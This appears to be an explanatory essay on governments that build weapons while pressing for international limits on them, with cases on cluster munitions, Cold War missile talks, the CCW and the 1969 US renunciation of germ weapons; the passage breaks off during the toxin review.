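# States that build a weapon while campaigning to restrict it internationally

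## What does it mean to build a weapon while campaigning to restrict it?

Governments have often developed, tested or stockpiled a weapon while asking other states to agree to limits on it. Britain did this with cluster munitions, which are bombs, shells or rockets that scatter many small bomblets over a wide area. Some of the bomblets fail to explode and go on killing civilians after the war. The Ministry of Defence ordered cluster artillery shells in November 2002, and deliveries arrived between March and July 2003, according to Hansard (2004), the official record of Parliament. Hansard (2003) lists 6,000 shells in one financial year and 20,100 in the next, with an option for 3,009 more. In February 2007 Britain and 45 other states pledged in Oslo to conclude a treaty against cluster munitions that cause "unacceptable harm to civilians". A month later the ministry retired its older types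 and kept the "smart" ones, which had self-destruct mechanisms, according to JURIST's *UK military to stop using 'dumb' cluster bombs* (2007). For more than a year, until Britain gave up the whole stock, its army held cluster munitions while its diplomats helped to write a ban on them.

A state has a dual posture when it develops, tests or holds a weapon and at the same time publicly seeks international limits on it. The weapons work can be secret, and the limits can be anything from a total ban to a cap on numbers or a rule about use. The definition applies whatever the state's motive. A government may be keeping the weapon to bargain with, or its foreign and defence ministries may disagree about it.

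A state that campaigns to restrict a weapon may be seeking an advantage rather than acting out of good will. *The Purposes of Arms Control*, an article in the *Texas National Security Review*, distinguishes three aims that governments pursue in arms talks: disarmament, stability (limiting the weapons that reward whoever strikes first) and advantage (holding a rival to less than one's own side keeps). In the naval agreements between the world wars, the United States and Britain held Japan to six units of naval strength for every ten of their own. Both called for limits on warships while keeping large fleets, and the limits they asked for favored them.

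Many states own a weapon and don't ask anyone to limit it. Their position may be open to other objections, but their words and conduct agree. The United States held this position on cluster munitions from 2000 until 2007, rejecting any negotiation on them in the main UN forum for such weapons, according to *Cluster munitions and the CCW*, a briefing by the British campaign group Article 36. In 2007 it reversed itself and called for talks in that forum while keeping its stockpile, so from then on it had a dual posture too.

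A dual posture is harder to distinguish from a change of mind. The Monitor's *Banning Cluster Munitions* recounts how dozens of governments went from defending cluster munitions to accepting a complete ban between 2006 and the end of 2008. Such governments hold the two positions one after the other, but because armies take time to dispose of weapons, most go through a period of condemning a weapon they still have. A workable test is whether the government has promised, with a date, to give up the same weapon it wants others to give up. Britain had done that by March 2007 for its "dumb" munitions, which the Ministry of Defence (2007) told Parliament it would withdraw at once instead of by the middle of the next decade. It had made no such promise about the M85, a newer bomblet that ministers did not class as "dumb" because it had a self-destruct mechanism, as the Foreign Affairs Committee's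 *Minutes of Evidence* show. By this test, Britain had a dual posture on the M85 until it withdrew that weapon too in May 2008.

### Stages of a weapon, stages of a restriction

A weapon goes through several stages. Scientists research whether an idea works, and engineers develop a design. The armed forces test it, factories mass-produce it, and units deploy it, meaning they have it available and know how to operate it. Eventually someone may use it.

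A restriction has stages as well. Someone proposes it and negotiators draft a text. At any point a state may declare a moratorium, a halt (usually to testing) that it can end whenever it likes. Governments sign the treaty to signal that they intend to be bound, and are committed in law once they ratify it, often after a vote in parliament. The last stage is compliance. The gaps between stages can be long. Britain signed the Convention on Cluster Munitions in December 2008, ratified it in May 2010 and became a full party that November, according to The Monitor's *United Kingdom*. The United States and the Soviet Union signed SALT II, an agreement on long-range nuclear weapons, in 1979 but never brought it into force.

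The severity of the contradiction depends on which of these stages coincide. A government that proposes a ban while researching the weapon in the laboratory can defend its position fairly easily. It can say that it needs to understand a weapon it wants to prohibit, and most weapons treaties don't restrict research. A government that proposes a ban while firing the weapon in a war will find its position much harder to defend.

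There is a contradiction only if the restriction also covers the stage the state has reached. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 prohibited the use of chemical and biological weapons in war but, as Johnson (2013) points out in *Arms Control and Disarmament Diplomacy*, not their production or stockpiling. A government that stockpiled mustard gas could therefore urge every country to respect the protocol without asking others to do anything it was not doing itself. Britain's position on cluster munitions in December 2006 was similarly consistent. According to Hansard (2006), ministers held that British forces might sometimes need the weapons and would use them within the laws of war, and they urged other countries to do likewise. Less than three months later, at Oslo, Britain endorsed a prohibition on use, production, transfer and stockpiling, which conflicted with its position that its forces might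 need the weapons. Even then, officials could maintain that the M85 caused no "unacceptable harm", because the Oslo text did not define the phrase.

Once a government signs a treaty, the general law of treaties obliges it not to defeat the treaty's purpose, even before ratification. A large new order for the weapon after signature is therefore hard to defend, and production after ratification is a plain violation. Possession may still be lawful after ratification, since the cluster munition convention, for example, gives each party eight years to destroy its stocks. A state that tests a weapon after declaring a moratorium breaks its promise but usually not the law. If it declares the moratorium just after finishing its own tests, it invites the complaint that it wants to deny other states the tests it has already done.

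### How states make arms treaties

For *Evolution of Treaties*, written for the Secure World Foundation, a space policy organisation, Bennett (2025) drew on 21 interviews with negotiators and other experts. In most of the cases he examined, officials had worked for years, sometimes decades, on definitions and methods of checking before formal talks began. Talks began when relations between the main powers allowed it and something, often a horrific use of the weapon, made the matter urgent. Small groups then did most of the drafting, and a chairperson assembled a text that everyone might accept. Bennett also found that trust between the parties helps but is not essential, because states join arms treaties for their own advantage. If he is right, a state whose conduct makes others suspicious can still get an agreement.

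Any member of a forum that decides by consensus can block a restriction on a weapon. The two best-known forums of this kind meet in Geneva: the Conference on Disarmament, which has been deadlocked for years, and the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty whose members add protocols on particular weapons. In November 2026 the CCW's 128 parties considered whether to open treaty negotiations on autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without human intervention. Campaigners counted 98 states as supporting a binding treaty or open to one, but opposition from the United States, Russia and other military powers prevented negotiations, as JURIST reported in *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). Løvold (2026) writes in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* that the text was weakened overnight: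 "negotiate" became "elaborate", and a reference to "prohibitions and restrictions" was removed. Løvold advocates a treaty, but JURIST reports the same outcome, a mandate to elaborate an instrument of undecided legal force.

In a stand-alone process, a few governments announce a goal and invite whoever accepts it. Norway started one in November 2006, after the United States, with British support, had blocked a proposal from 27 states for cluster munition talks in the CCW. Participants committed in the Oslo Conference on Cluster Munitions' *Oslo Declaration* (2007) to concluding a binding prohibition by 2008, and from then on no single state could stop the others. Johnson credits forums of this kind with both the Mine Ban Treaty of 1997 and the cluster munition convention. The drawback is that important states may not take part. China, Israel, Russia and the United States all stayed away from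 the Oslo process, whereas the CCW included all the largest owners and producers, according to *Unacceptable Harm*, a history of the talks from UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute.

States that have a weapon sometimes write the treaty that restricts it. The United States and the Soviet Union kept control of the talks on the 1968 nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty by submitting identical drafts, and Johnson calls the 1972 ban on biological weapons "another bilaterally managed treaty in multilateral clothing".

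A state that builds a weapon while campaigning to restrict it faces different risks in different negotiating venues. In a consensus forum it can safely call for limits, because it can veto any that would constrain it. It has no such veto in a stand-alone process like the one in Oslo on cluster munitions. According to UNIDIR, the West European members of NATO entered that process expecting to keep their newer cluster munitions and also claim the humanitarian high ground, but it went further than they had planned. One venue can also put pressure on another. In November 2007 the CCW's members finally agreed to "negotiate a proposal" on cluster munitions, a step that was unlikely without the rival Oslo process, according to an article in Disarmament Diplomacy.

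Whatever the venue, the parties to an agreement need verification, a way to check that the others are keeping it. For nuclear weapons the methods are mature. States watch one another with satellites and electronic surveillance, and many treaties forbid interference with this monitoring. The notes to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty on AI, record that inspectors made hundreds of visits in the first few years of START I, the 1991 treaty that cut American and Soviet long-range nuclear forces. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) argues that such checks carry weight because they rest on physical measurements that trained experts can validate independently against objective standards.

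Verification is weaker for other weapons. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) notes that the Chemical Weapons Convention provides for "challenge inspections", which no state party has ever used, and that the Biological Weapons Convention has no formal verification and has been notoriously violated. Where verification is this weak, a government can campaign for a treaty, sign it and keep building the weapon with little fear of exposure. It is also hard for a government that has stopped to show that it has.

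### Judging whether the dual posture helped

Cases as different as germ weapons and anti-satellite missiles can be compared by whether an agreement followed, whether the possessor's involvement weakened or strengthened its terms, whether the possessor joined, and whether it complied.

Whether an agreement exists is the easiest thing to establish, but "agreement" needs a minimum definition. A binding treaty counts, and a declared moratorium counts for less. A mandate to "elaborate" something, like the CCW's of 2026, does not count until it produces a result.

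A possessor's effect on a treaty's terms is harder to judge. It knows how the weapon works and has a stockpile to give up, and both can make the treaty stronger. But it also tends to want extra time, or exemptions for particular weapons, uses or owners. Britain told the Oslo conference that the treaty would need a transition period in which owners could keep prohibited munitions until they found replacements. The Non-Proliferation Treaty makes much larger allowances for possessors. Its five recognised nuclear powers accepted a weakly worded commitment to disarm and no monitoring, while every other member accepted strict safeguards. India called the treaty discriminatory and refused to sign it.

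Joining a treaty means ratifying it, since a state can sign and never ratify. Observers can judge compliance only as far as they can verify it. Britain is an easy case. The Monitor records that it finished destroying 190,828 cluster munitions, containing 38.7 million bomblets, in December 2013.

Efforts to restrict weapons can have different results. The cluster munition convention came quickly and prohibits a great deal, but the biggest owners have not joined. Nearly every state has joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, though on unequal terms. Someone who hopes a treaty will make a weapon shameful will prefer the first outcome, while someone who mainly wants the large arsenals under some kind of rule will prefer the second.

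Good results on all four tests would still not show that the weapon had helped, because nobody can know whether the talks would have gone worse without it. If Britain had never bought the shells, it might have argued for a complete ban from the first day of the Oslo process, or nobody might have cared what it argued.

Historians have to use substitutes. They can compare owners with non-owners in the same talks, compare negotiations before and after a test, or search the archives for what moved the delegates. Other events complicate all three methods. Israel's bombardment of southern Lebanon in 2006 left hundreds of thousands of unexploded bomblets in fields and villages, and it would have put cluster munitions on the agenda regardless of Britain's stockpile. The archives are also uneven. *The Purposes of Arms Control* notes that historians have few documents from the Soviet side.

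Building a weapon may also help to restrict it by showing that it has little military use. Bennett lists relatively obsolete weapons among the areas where treaties have succeeded, and Johnson attributes the biological weapons ban to the superpowers' recognition that such weapons were not a usable military asset. If so, a large programme followed by a ban might show only that the generals had learned from the programme that the weapon was not worth having. This would help in a very different way from trading the weapon away for a concession.

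Bennett chose the ten treaties at the centre of his study partly for their ratifications and record of compliance. That suits a study of how successful treaties come about, but it cannot show how often a practice fails. Suppose, to use invented figures, that 50 governments built a weapon while seeking limits on it and 8 of them got a treaty, while 5 sought limits without building and 2 of them got one. Anyone who studied only the ten treaties would find that builders were behind eight of them and might conclude that building is the way to get an agreement, even though builders succeeded 16 per cent of the time and the others 40 per cent. The real figures are unknown, partly because failed campaigns leave so little evidence. In 1946 the United States, then the only country with atomic bombs, proposed international control of atomic energy in the Baruch Plan. The plan failed, so it appears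 on no list of treaties, and the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China went on to build their own bombs.

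## Why do governments do both at once?

Governments build weapons while campaigning to restrict them for several reasons, and these can conflict. A state that builds a weapon to trade it away must be willing to give it up, while one that builds it as insurance wants to keep it.

### Trading and insurance

A bargaining chip is a weapon programme that a government continues in order to give it up for a concession. Cooper (2025), a former Pentagon arms control official, makes the fullest recent case for the practice in *The Lost Art of the Bargaining Chip*. He assumes that a nuclear rival negotiates seriously only when a treaty serves its own interests. He argues that Russia and China had no reason to accept limits because they spent more than a decade enlarging their arsenals while the United States mostly replaced old weapons with similar numbers of new ones. He therefore recommends a dual-track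 policy, in which a government announces that it will negotiate limits while proceeding with the weapon. The United States would put 25 to 50 more warheads on its existing long-range missiles and explore a new heavy missile. It would also propose a treaty giving all three countries the same ceiling, at or below the current American level. Cooper wants the build-up to stay small because he thinks a bid for superiority would all but rule out an agreement.

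*Bargaining With Nuclear Modernization* (Woolf, 2020) points to a contradiction in treating weapons as bargaining chips, since a weapon can't be both proof of a firm commitment and something the government is ready to give up. Members of Congress argued over a similar problem in 1970, when the Nixon administration defended Safeguard, a system for shooting down incoming missiles, as a bargaining chip for its talks with Moscow. Some thought that funding research would give the negotiators enough to work with. Others replied that without a commitment to deploy the system, the United States would have nothing to trade, and they won. Cooper and Woolf disagree about whether such chips achieved much in the Cold War.

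A government that hopes to trade a weapon away may still fear that the talks will fail or the other side will cheat. If it has dispersed its engineers and closed its production lines, it may need years to catch up. The United States guarded against this risk in the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972, which at first allowed each superpower two missile defence bases. Some American officials wanted to ban missile defences completely, including tests, because a total ban would be easier to verify. The Pentagon insisted on keeping the right to test. According to *The Purposes of Arms Control*, its leaders accepted a higher risk of Soviet cheating so that the United States could resume deployment later. The treaty also did not restrict research short of testing, and it let either side withdraw if its "supreme interests" were at stake.

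Research is inexpensive insurance and alarms other states little, but deploying a weapon costs more and is more threatening. In 1979 NATO decided to station new American missiles in Western Europe and to offer the Soviet Union talks on limiting missiles of that range. Woolf notes that NATO also made clear that it needed to modernise its missiles even if Moscow limited its new SS-20 missile. The Soviet Union could reasonably have asked what it would gain by agreeing to such a limit.

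### Keeping a lead

A state that is ahead may seek limits to preserve its lead. One argument for this is that some governments are more likely than others to start wars, so an agreement that keeps the peaceful side ahead makes war less likely. The weakness is that nearly every government thinks it is the peaceful one. In May 1969 Henry Kissinger, the national security adviser, told President Nixon that an agreement with Moscow could preserve "'equality' at worst and a U.S. edge at best". In 1971 the Pentagon went further, asking for four American missile defence bases to one Soviet base, and later for a system of thousands of interceptors while the Soviet Union stayed at its single site near Moscow. Nixon and Kissinger concluded that the Soviets would never accept anything but equal numbers.

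A government can also protect its lead by defining the problem to exclude its own weapon. *Negotiating Primacy* (2025) describes how the Reagan administration reworked the idea of strategic stability, which by then usually meant that neither superpower should gain by striking first. Officials stressed the stabilising features of new American systems, including offensive weapons and a planned missile shield, and played down American missiles' growing ability to destroy Soviet ones. Britain likewise defined the problem in a way that excluded its M85. A government may sincerely believe in such a distinction, but other states have good reason to ask for proof.

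### Deflecting criticism

A government may join a campaign for limits because staying out would look bad. Mantilla's *Deflective Cooperation* (2023) uses British, American, French, Mexican and Red Cross archives to show how this motive shaped the 1980 Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW).

From 1968 a coalition of non-aligned states, which Sweden and Mexico came to lead, pressed for bans on weapons such as napalm, landmines and cluster bombs. It worked through the UN General Assembly, where every state has one vote and the coalition could win. The United States was using napalm in Vietnam and did not intend to stop. Britain and the Soviet Union did not want bans either. But the superpowers were competing for the allegiance of newly independent countries, and neither wanted to be alone in opposing a humanitarian proposal. When a Swedish-led resolution passed by 81 votes to 3 in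 1972, the major Western powers abstained.

The sceptics stayed in the talks and steered them. A large diplomatic conference was about to revise the laws of war, and it would take decisions by vote. Western governments' most useful step was to persuade Sweden to let separate meetings of government experts handle the weapons, because those meetings could only discuss and report. The meetings, held in Lucerne in 1974 and Lugano in 1976, drew about 45 delegations, compared with 125 at the main conference. The Red Cross seems to have picked the towns to save money, but British officials privately preferred them because Sweden's negotiator, Hans Blix, would find fewer supporters there than in Geneva. The Western delegations then produced their own national studies to cast doubt on Swedish evidence about the injuries these weapons cause, and few other delegations had the expertise to reply. From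 late 1974, American and Soviet delegates quietly coordinated their tactics.

Western officials decided after Lucerne that they would lose all credibility if they only attacked Sweden's proposals, so they began to write their own. Britain drafted rules on the use of landmines. The Dutch, with Canadian help, drafted rules on incendiary weapons. Switzerland proposed a ban on weapons whose fragments X-rays can't detect, and the Western group eagerly backed it because no state was known to possess such a weapon. In 1977 the drafter of the British landmine rules wrote that the ideal task was "to be thoroughly hypocritical", appearing to help while making sure the work made no progress. The sceptics never got a formal consensus rule, but they got a gentleman's agreement to seek consensus, and that custom still lets a few states hold up the CCW.

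Mantilla calls this deflective cooperation, which means joining negotiations in order to steer them towards a weak agreement. The convention restricts how armies may use mines and incendiary weapons but has no provisions for verification or enforcement. Still, Mantilla doesn't call it a sham. The non-aligned states won some protection for civilians and a review mechanism that kept the subject in a forum open to every country. A week before the talks ended, the United States gave way on the use of incendiary weapons in thinly populated areas, and the Soviet Union felt obliged to follow. The evidence of motives is strongest for the British, who wrote theirs down, while evidence of Soviet motives comes mostly from Western records.

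### Ministries that disagree

Sometimes a government does both without anyone planning it, because its officials disagree. In 1969 Melvin Laird, Nixon's defense secretary, wanted to build the Safeguard missile defence system at twelve sites. Secretary of State William Rogers and Gerard Smith, who ran the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, wanted to ban missile defences as soon as possible. The Senate approved the first phase of Safeguard only when the vice president broke a tie, and Laird concluded that Congress would not soon pay for the rest. He then backed strict limits, which would at least hold the Soviet Union to the level Congress would allow the United States.

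Both camps could support the treaty that followed because they expected different things from it. Rogers and Smith got immediate limits that they considered permanent, while Laird's side considered the limits temporary and got a base, continued testing and a way to withdraw. Foreign governments saw what looked like a single American policy of restricting a technology while developing it, and they had no simple way to tell which camp would prevail.

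### How building can hurt the campaign

A programme that makes sense to the government running it may still damage the case for limits, because a rival may imitate it. How often this happens is disputed. The National Institute for Public Policy (2021), an American think tank, rejects both the idea that American programmes provoke others and the idea that American restraint would lead them to hold back. Cooper's account of the past decade supports only the second point, since Russia and China expanded their forces while the United States held its numbers roughly steady. A rival that ignores restraint may still respond to a build-up, and Cooper himself is counting on Russia and China to respond, though by negotiating. Woolf observes that the weaker side has other options, and during the Cold War the Soviet Union expanded some of its forces while agreeing to limit others.

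Building a weapon also makes others suspect that the builder will not stop. A programme creates contracts, jobs and military units whose supporters will defend it when the time comes to trade it away. Past conduct can add to the suspicion. The Reagan administration defended its MX missile as a bargaining chip, but Woolf finds no evidence that it planned to cancel the missile.

Finally, the builder may lose credibility. A hypocrisy cost is the influence or standing a state loses when its conduct contradicts what it asks of others. How often other governments impose one is an empirical question, but British officials in the 1970s plainly expected it. Their fear led them to join the talks rather than give up the weapons, because they thought open opposition would do them more harm than insincere support. So although a hypocrisy cost can punish a state for building a weapon while campaigning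 to restrict it, the prospect of that cost can also lead a state to do both.

### When an insincere campaign binds the campaigner

A government that supports restrictions insincerely also risks rhetorical entrapment, in which its own public commitments drive it to accept more than it intended. Schimmelfennig developed the theory in *The Community Trap* to explain why the European Union opened membership talks with Central and East European countries in 1998. In the early 1990s, only three of its twelve members, Britain, Denmark and Germany, wanted a firm commitment to enlargement, and the applicants had little bargaining power. But the Community had always described itself as a home for Europe's liberal democracies. Supporters of enlargement contrasted this description with the other members' reluctance, and those members could not openly object without damaging their credibility.

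Entrapment begins when a government publicly endorses a standard, sincerely or not. Later it wants to depart from the standard, and others expose the inconsistency before an audience whose opinion it values. It can try to escape by playing the standard down, reinterpreting it, denying that it applies or appealing to a competing principle, which is easier when the standard is vague. If no escape looks credible, the government stops objecting and behaves as though it had meant what it said, although its interests have not changed. The theory is hard to test because the main evidence is the objections that nobody raises. Schimmelfennig acknowledges that he has no direct evidence of what officials were thinking.

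Military rivals usually don't share a community as members of the European Union do. Leuffen, Dimitrova and colleagues (2024), in *Rhetorical action in a liberal international order in crisis*, found strong overall support for the theory after Russia's invasion of Ukraine, but warned that even within Europe, populist governments and weakening liberal norms limit where it applies. Mantilla thinks fear of isolation moved the great powers in the 1970s. He doesn't think critics entrapped them, because they had never accepted that the weapons were inhumane. Britain's later policy on cluster munitions is a better candidate for entrapment, because Britain had endorsed a standard at Oslo.

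The theory also helps to explain the "zero option", President Reagan's offer in November 1981 to cancel the missiles that NATO had planned for Europe if the Soviet Union scrapped all its own intermediate-range missiles. Wittner, in *The Surprising Effect of the Nuclear Freeze Movement*, quotes several American officials who recalled that its Pentagon designers expected Moscow to refuse, leaving the United States free to deploy. The offer also responded to protesters in European cities, whose banners had demanded much the same thing. Robert McFarlane, later Reagan's national security adviser, explained that a government needs a plausible basis for deploying a weapon and that "the most plausible is that you're willing to do away with it". Alexander Haig, the secretary of state, objected that the United States would appear to be using the talks "simply as a cover for a desire to build up its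 nuclear arsenal". Most of this is recollection, but the written directive gave the negotiators no fallback position.

One American participant, in ADST's *Paul Nitze and a Walk in the Woods* (2016), recalled that people thought the proposal "impossible and ridiculous". But in 1987 Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev essentially accepted it, and the United States could hardly reject its own offer. Its allies were in a similar position. According to *The zero option and NATO's dual-track decision*, NATO governments had decided in 1979 that they needed the missiles, but they lacked the political will to rule out an agreement that would remove them.

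Granieri, by contrast, argues in *It's Only Easy in Retrospect* that Reagan detested nuclear weapons, meant the offer, and regarded the build-up and the negotiations as one strategy. If so, the offer trapped some of Reagan's officials but not Reagan. Similarly, the Soviet officials who drafted a plan to abolish nuclear weapons expected the Americans to refuse and hoped to gain a propaganda advantage, according to the National Security Archive, a research institute in Washington. Gorbachev took the plan seriously, and by adopting it he "trapped" his own military. In both countries sceptics wrote a proposal for show, and a leader who wanted an agreement then used it. A government divided between ministries may therefore be easier to entrap than a united one, because someone inside it wants the commitment to hold.

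### A worked example

A simple model shows how a single weapons programme can make a treaty both more and less likely. Suppose states A and B can each build a weapon or hold back, and A is campaigning for a treaty under which both hold back. The numbers show how much each state values each outcome.

| | B holds back | B builds |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 0, B gets 4 |
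| **A builds** | A gets 4, B gets 0 | A gets 1, B gets 1 |

If A has no weapons programme and no prospect of one, B's payoff is 3 if it signs the treaty and 4 if it builds alone, so it refuses to sign. If A is building, B can no longer build alone. Its payoff is then 1 if there is no treaty and both states build, and 3 if both keep a treaty, so it has a reason to sign. This is the argument for building a weapon as a bargaining chip.

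But A might sign and go on building in secret. Let p be the probability that it does. B then gets 0 with probability p and 3 with probability 1 − p, so signing is worth 3(1 − p) on average, which is more than 1 only if p is below two thirds.

The calculation assumes that B keeps its promise because it would be caught if it cheated. Otherwise, B could sign and build secretly, getting 4 if A kept its word and 1 if A cheated too. This averages 4 − 3p, which is always 1 more than B would get by signing honestly, and neither side could rely on the other's signature.

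A's programme lowers what B gets without a treaty from 4 to 1, which makes A's offer more attractive. But it may also raise p, because a state with trained engineers, finished designs and working factories can cheat more easily. If p is 0.2 while the programme is still in the laboratory, signing is worth 2.4 to B, and B signs. If A then builds factories and stocks and p rises to 0.7, signing is worth only 0.9, less than the 1 B gets without a treaty, so B does better to keep building. Inspections or supervised destruction of the factories could lower p again.

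A may not need to build. If B expects A to start a programme as soon as B does, B can't count on getting 4 by being the only one to build, so A's ability to build serves as the bargaining chip. Some members of Congress made a similar argument in 1970 when they proposed to fund only research on missile defence. But B must believe that A would respond, and B may think it can finish before A catches up.

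The outcome also depends on why B wants the weapon. Suppose that building alone is worth only 2 to B, because the weapon has little military use or would disgrace its owner. B would then sign even if A had never started, since 3 is more than 2. A's programme would add nothing to the offer and would only give B a reason to doubt A's promise. We can't tell from theory alone which case applies to a given weapon, or how far a programme raises p.

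## Did germ-weapon programmes help or hinder the 1972 ban?

In 1925 governments meeting in Geneva agreed not to use poison gas in war and, at Poland's suggestion, extended the ban to germ weapons, according to the United Nations. The resulting Geneva Protocol restricted only use, and many governments reserved the right to use these weapons against an enemy that used them first. The United States had signed but not ratified the protocol when it began to develop biological weapons in 1942. These weapons spread microbes, or the poisons that some organisms produce, to kill or disable people.

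*President Nixon's Decision to Renounce the U.S. Offensive Biological Weapons Program* (Tucker and Mahan, 2009) describes the American programme's laboratory in Maryland, testing ground in Utah and factory in Arkansas. By the late 1960s the US Army had seven agents in refrigerated storage, three lethal and four meant to disable, according to Jonathan Tucker's *Biological warfare* in Issues in Science and Technology. Britain had started its programme in 1934 because it feared a German germ attack. In 1944 Winston Churchill asked Washington for 500,000 anthrax bombs to hold in case Hitler used germs, but the war ended before the American factory was ready. By the late 1950s Britain had given up offensive work and kept only defensive research. The Soviet programme, which began in 1928, later outgrew all the others.

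When talks on a ban began in the late 1960s, Britain was campaigning for one but had no germ weapons. The United States had them and was not campaigning against them. Only the Soviet Union did both throughout, and its weapons programme was secret.

### Britain separates germs from gas

British officials took up the subject in 1967, when the UN General Assembly was increasingly alarmed by the American use of tear gas and herbicides in Vietnam. Zanders (2018), in *The Meaning of 'Emergency Assistance'*, explains why they did not try to strengthen the Geneva Protocol instead. The United States had not joined it and insisted that tear gas was not a chemical weapon. Egypt was a party but was using gas in Yemen, which was not. A ban on making chemical weapons would also need inspections, and the Soviet Union opposed intrusive ones. A treaty on germ weapons alone seemed more achievable, although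 several senior officials disliked proposing a ban that nobody could verify.

The Americans disliked that too, and warned London that they would feel obliged to attack any treaty without verification. The two governments compromised on a discussion paper, which Britain gave to the disarmament committee in Geneva on 6 August 1968. Introducing it, the British minister Fred Mulley said that no country was a "microbiological weapon State" and that "we are all on the same footing". The American stockpile made that untrue, but the idea allowed Britain to propose a treaty with the same duties for everyone, unlike the Non-Proliferation Treaty that the same committee had just finished.

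Mulley presented a full draft on 10 July 1969, and told Parliament the same day that it would ban "not only the use, but also the production and possession" of biological agents, as Hansard records. The draft prohibited research aimed at production, and gave owners three months to destroy their stocks or convert them to peaceful purposes. It contained no routine inspections, but a state that believed it had suffered a germ attack could complain directly to the UN Secretary-General, who would investigate without waiting for the Security Council, where any permanent member could have blocked an investigation. Complaints about secret production would have to go through the council, because the accused state might refuse to let investigators in.

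Most of the committee barely discussed these details, because they objected to separating germs from gas at all. In September 1969 the Soviet Union and eight allies proposed a rival treaty covering both. According to NTI, an American non-profit that works on weapons of mass destruction, they argued that the Geneva Protocol had always treated the two together and that a ban on germs alone might speed up a chemical arms race. Many non-aligned countries agreed. The proposal also gave Moscow a propaganda advantage, since it would have required the United States to give up a chemical arsenal it was determined to keep.

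### The American review

Laird, the defense secretary, had already warned Kissinger on 30 April 1969 that criticism of the chemical and biological programmes would grow, and had asked for a review. Kissinger ordered one, the first in more than 15 years, on 28 May in a directive known as NSSM 59. His staff at the National Security Council wrote that there was no "comprehensive or coherent national policy" for deciding the programmes' purpose. That July the American ambassador in Geneva said his government was unsure whether it wanted a separate treaty on germ weapons.

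The Pentagon was late with its share of the work, which made things harder for the diplomats. Charles Yost, the ambassador to the UN, wrote to Kissinger that his delegation would be in considerable difficulty if the position stayed unsettled, according to summaries in the State Department's *Chemical and Biological Warfare; Geneva Protocol; Biological Weapons Convention*. Minutes at the Nixon Library (2019) show that on 30 October a committee under Kissinger sent the draft study back. The committee's members wanted a clearer line between offensive and defensive research, and wanted the president to decide what to do about the British draft.

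The National Security Council met on 18 November. Laird favoured keeping only research for defence and to guard against technological surprise, and State Department officials advised Secretary of State Rogers to support him. Lee DuBridge, the president's science adviser, had gone further in October, endorsing an expert panel's advice to renounce offensive biological warfare, stop buying material for it and destroy the stocks.

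The Joint Chiefs of Staff, who lead the armed services, wanted to keep a biological capability. They argued that an enemy might hesitate to use germs if it expected the same in return. Nobody in Washington knew much about the Soviet programme, so giving up an existing option seemed rash, and a closed factory and dispersed team would take years to replace. Agents that disabled people without killing them might also give a commander a less deadly choice. These are serious arguments, and the Pentagon later used the one about lost time, a form of insurance, to protect missile defence tests. Its weakness here was that the United States could already answer a germ attack with nuclear or chemical weapons.

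Nixon rejected the advice of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. On 25 November 1969 he announced that the United States would renounce all biological warfare, limit its research to defence and dispose of its stocks, and that it supported the aims of the British draft. He also promised to ask the Senate to approve the Geneva Protocol. In his *Statement on Chemical and Biological Defense Policies and Programs* (Public Papers of the Presidents, 1969), he said he hoped to contribute to peace "by the examples we set today".

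In public, Nixon gave immunization and safety measures as examples of the research that would continue. His secret instructions to the government, in the State Department's *National Security Decision Memorandum 35* (1969), also allowed officials to study the "offensive aspects" of biological agents where they needed to know what to defend against. This is reasonable in principle, since nobody can design a vaccine or a mask without some idea of the attack. But an experiment that helps a defender may also help an attacker, and a foreign government can't see which purpose the scientists have in mind.

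Senate hearings in 1975 revealed that the CIA had kept a small stock of biological agents and toxins despite the president's order to destroy them. Wampler (2001) suggests in *The Nixon Administration's Decision to End U.S. Biological Warfare Programs* that this, together with the room left for offensive studies, led Soviet officials to suspect that the Americans had never stopped. The Soviet programme was by then almost fifty years old, so this suspicion can't have started it, but it may have helped the programme's supporters to defend it.

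### Why Nixon gave up germs

The public explanation was that biological weapons had "massive, unpredictable and potentially uncontrollable consequences" and might cause global epidemics. Tucker thinks this was demonstrably false. None of the agents in the American arsenal spread from person to person, so they could not have started a global epidemic. The army's field trials had shown that the agents behaved fairly predictably in a wide range of weather and, in the Pacific in 1964, that an attack on a whole city was feasible.

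Scientists outside the army judged the weapons differently. Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist who knew Kissinger, gave him studies arguing that they carried high risks and had limited use. Both views can be right, because a weapon can succeed in a trial and still add little for a country with thousands of nuclear warheads, especially if it takes days to take effect and may drift into friendly territory.

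The same weapon might be very useful to a poor country. Tucker finds it plausible that American planners feared a "poor man's atomic bomb", which small states could acquire cheaply and use to offset American nuclear power. If so, Nixon had good reason to persuade the world that germ weapons were useless, whatever the trials had shown. The United States would then have been trying to stop others from copying it, though this case would be unusual because it had to give up its own weapon to send that message. There is little direct evidence of this reasoning from November 1969, but officials did make the same argument about toxins a few weeks later.

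Protecting the chemical arsenal was another motive. Under NSDM 35 officials could no longer use the term "chemical and biological warfare" and had to refer to two separate programmes. In a December memorandum explaining the change to the other departments, Laird mentioned the "potential humanitarian dividends" of keeping them apart. The United States would keep its lethal chemical weapons to deter others and retaliate. It would also go on using tear gas and herbicides in Vietnam, and planned to declare that the Geneva Protocol did not cover them.

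The administration was under attack over Vietnam at the time. Laird had asked for the review because of criticism, and DuBridge wanted wide publicity for a renunciation to counter what he called a "large reservoir of skepticism, cynicism, and incredulity". The day after the announcement, Nixon had Kissinger tell the White House staff that Lyndon Johnson, his predecessor, could not have achieved it.

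The critics' main complaints, however, were about chemical weapons. The United States was using tear gas and herbicides in Vietnam, and the most notorious accident of the period, which killed 3,000 sheep in Utah in 1968, involved nerve gas. Nixon responded by giving up germ weapons, which the Pentagon valued less. Public pressure probably explains why he acted in 1969, and the low value of germ weapons to a nuclear power explains why he gave those up. Fear that others could copy them cheaply was a further reason, but there is less evidence that it was decisive.

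### The toxin decision

Officials disagreed over whether Nixon's announcement had renounced toxins, because these poisons are made by living things but are not alive and can't infect anyone. The disagreement reached the *New York Times*. On the last day of 1969, Kissinger ordered a review in *National Security Study Memorandum 85* of toxins' military value and how they would affect America's international position.

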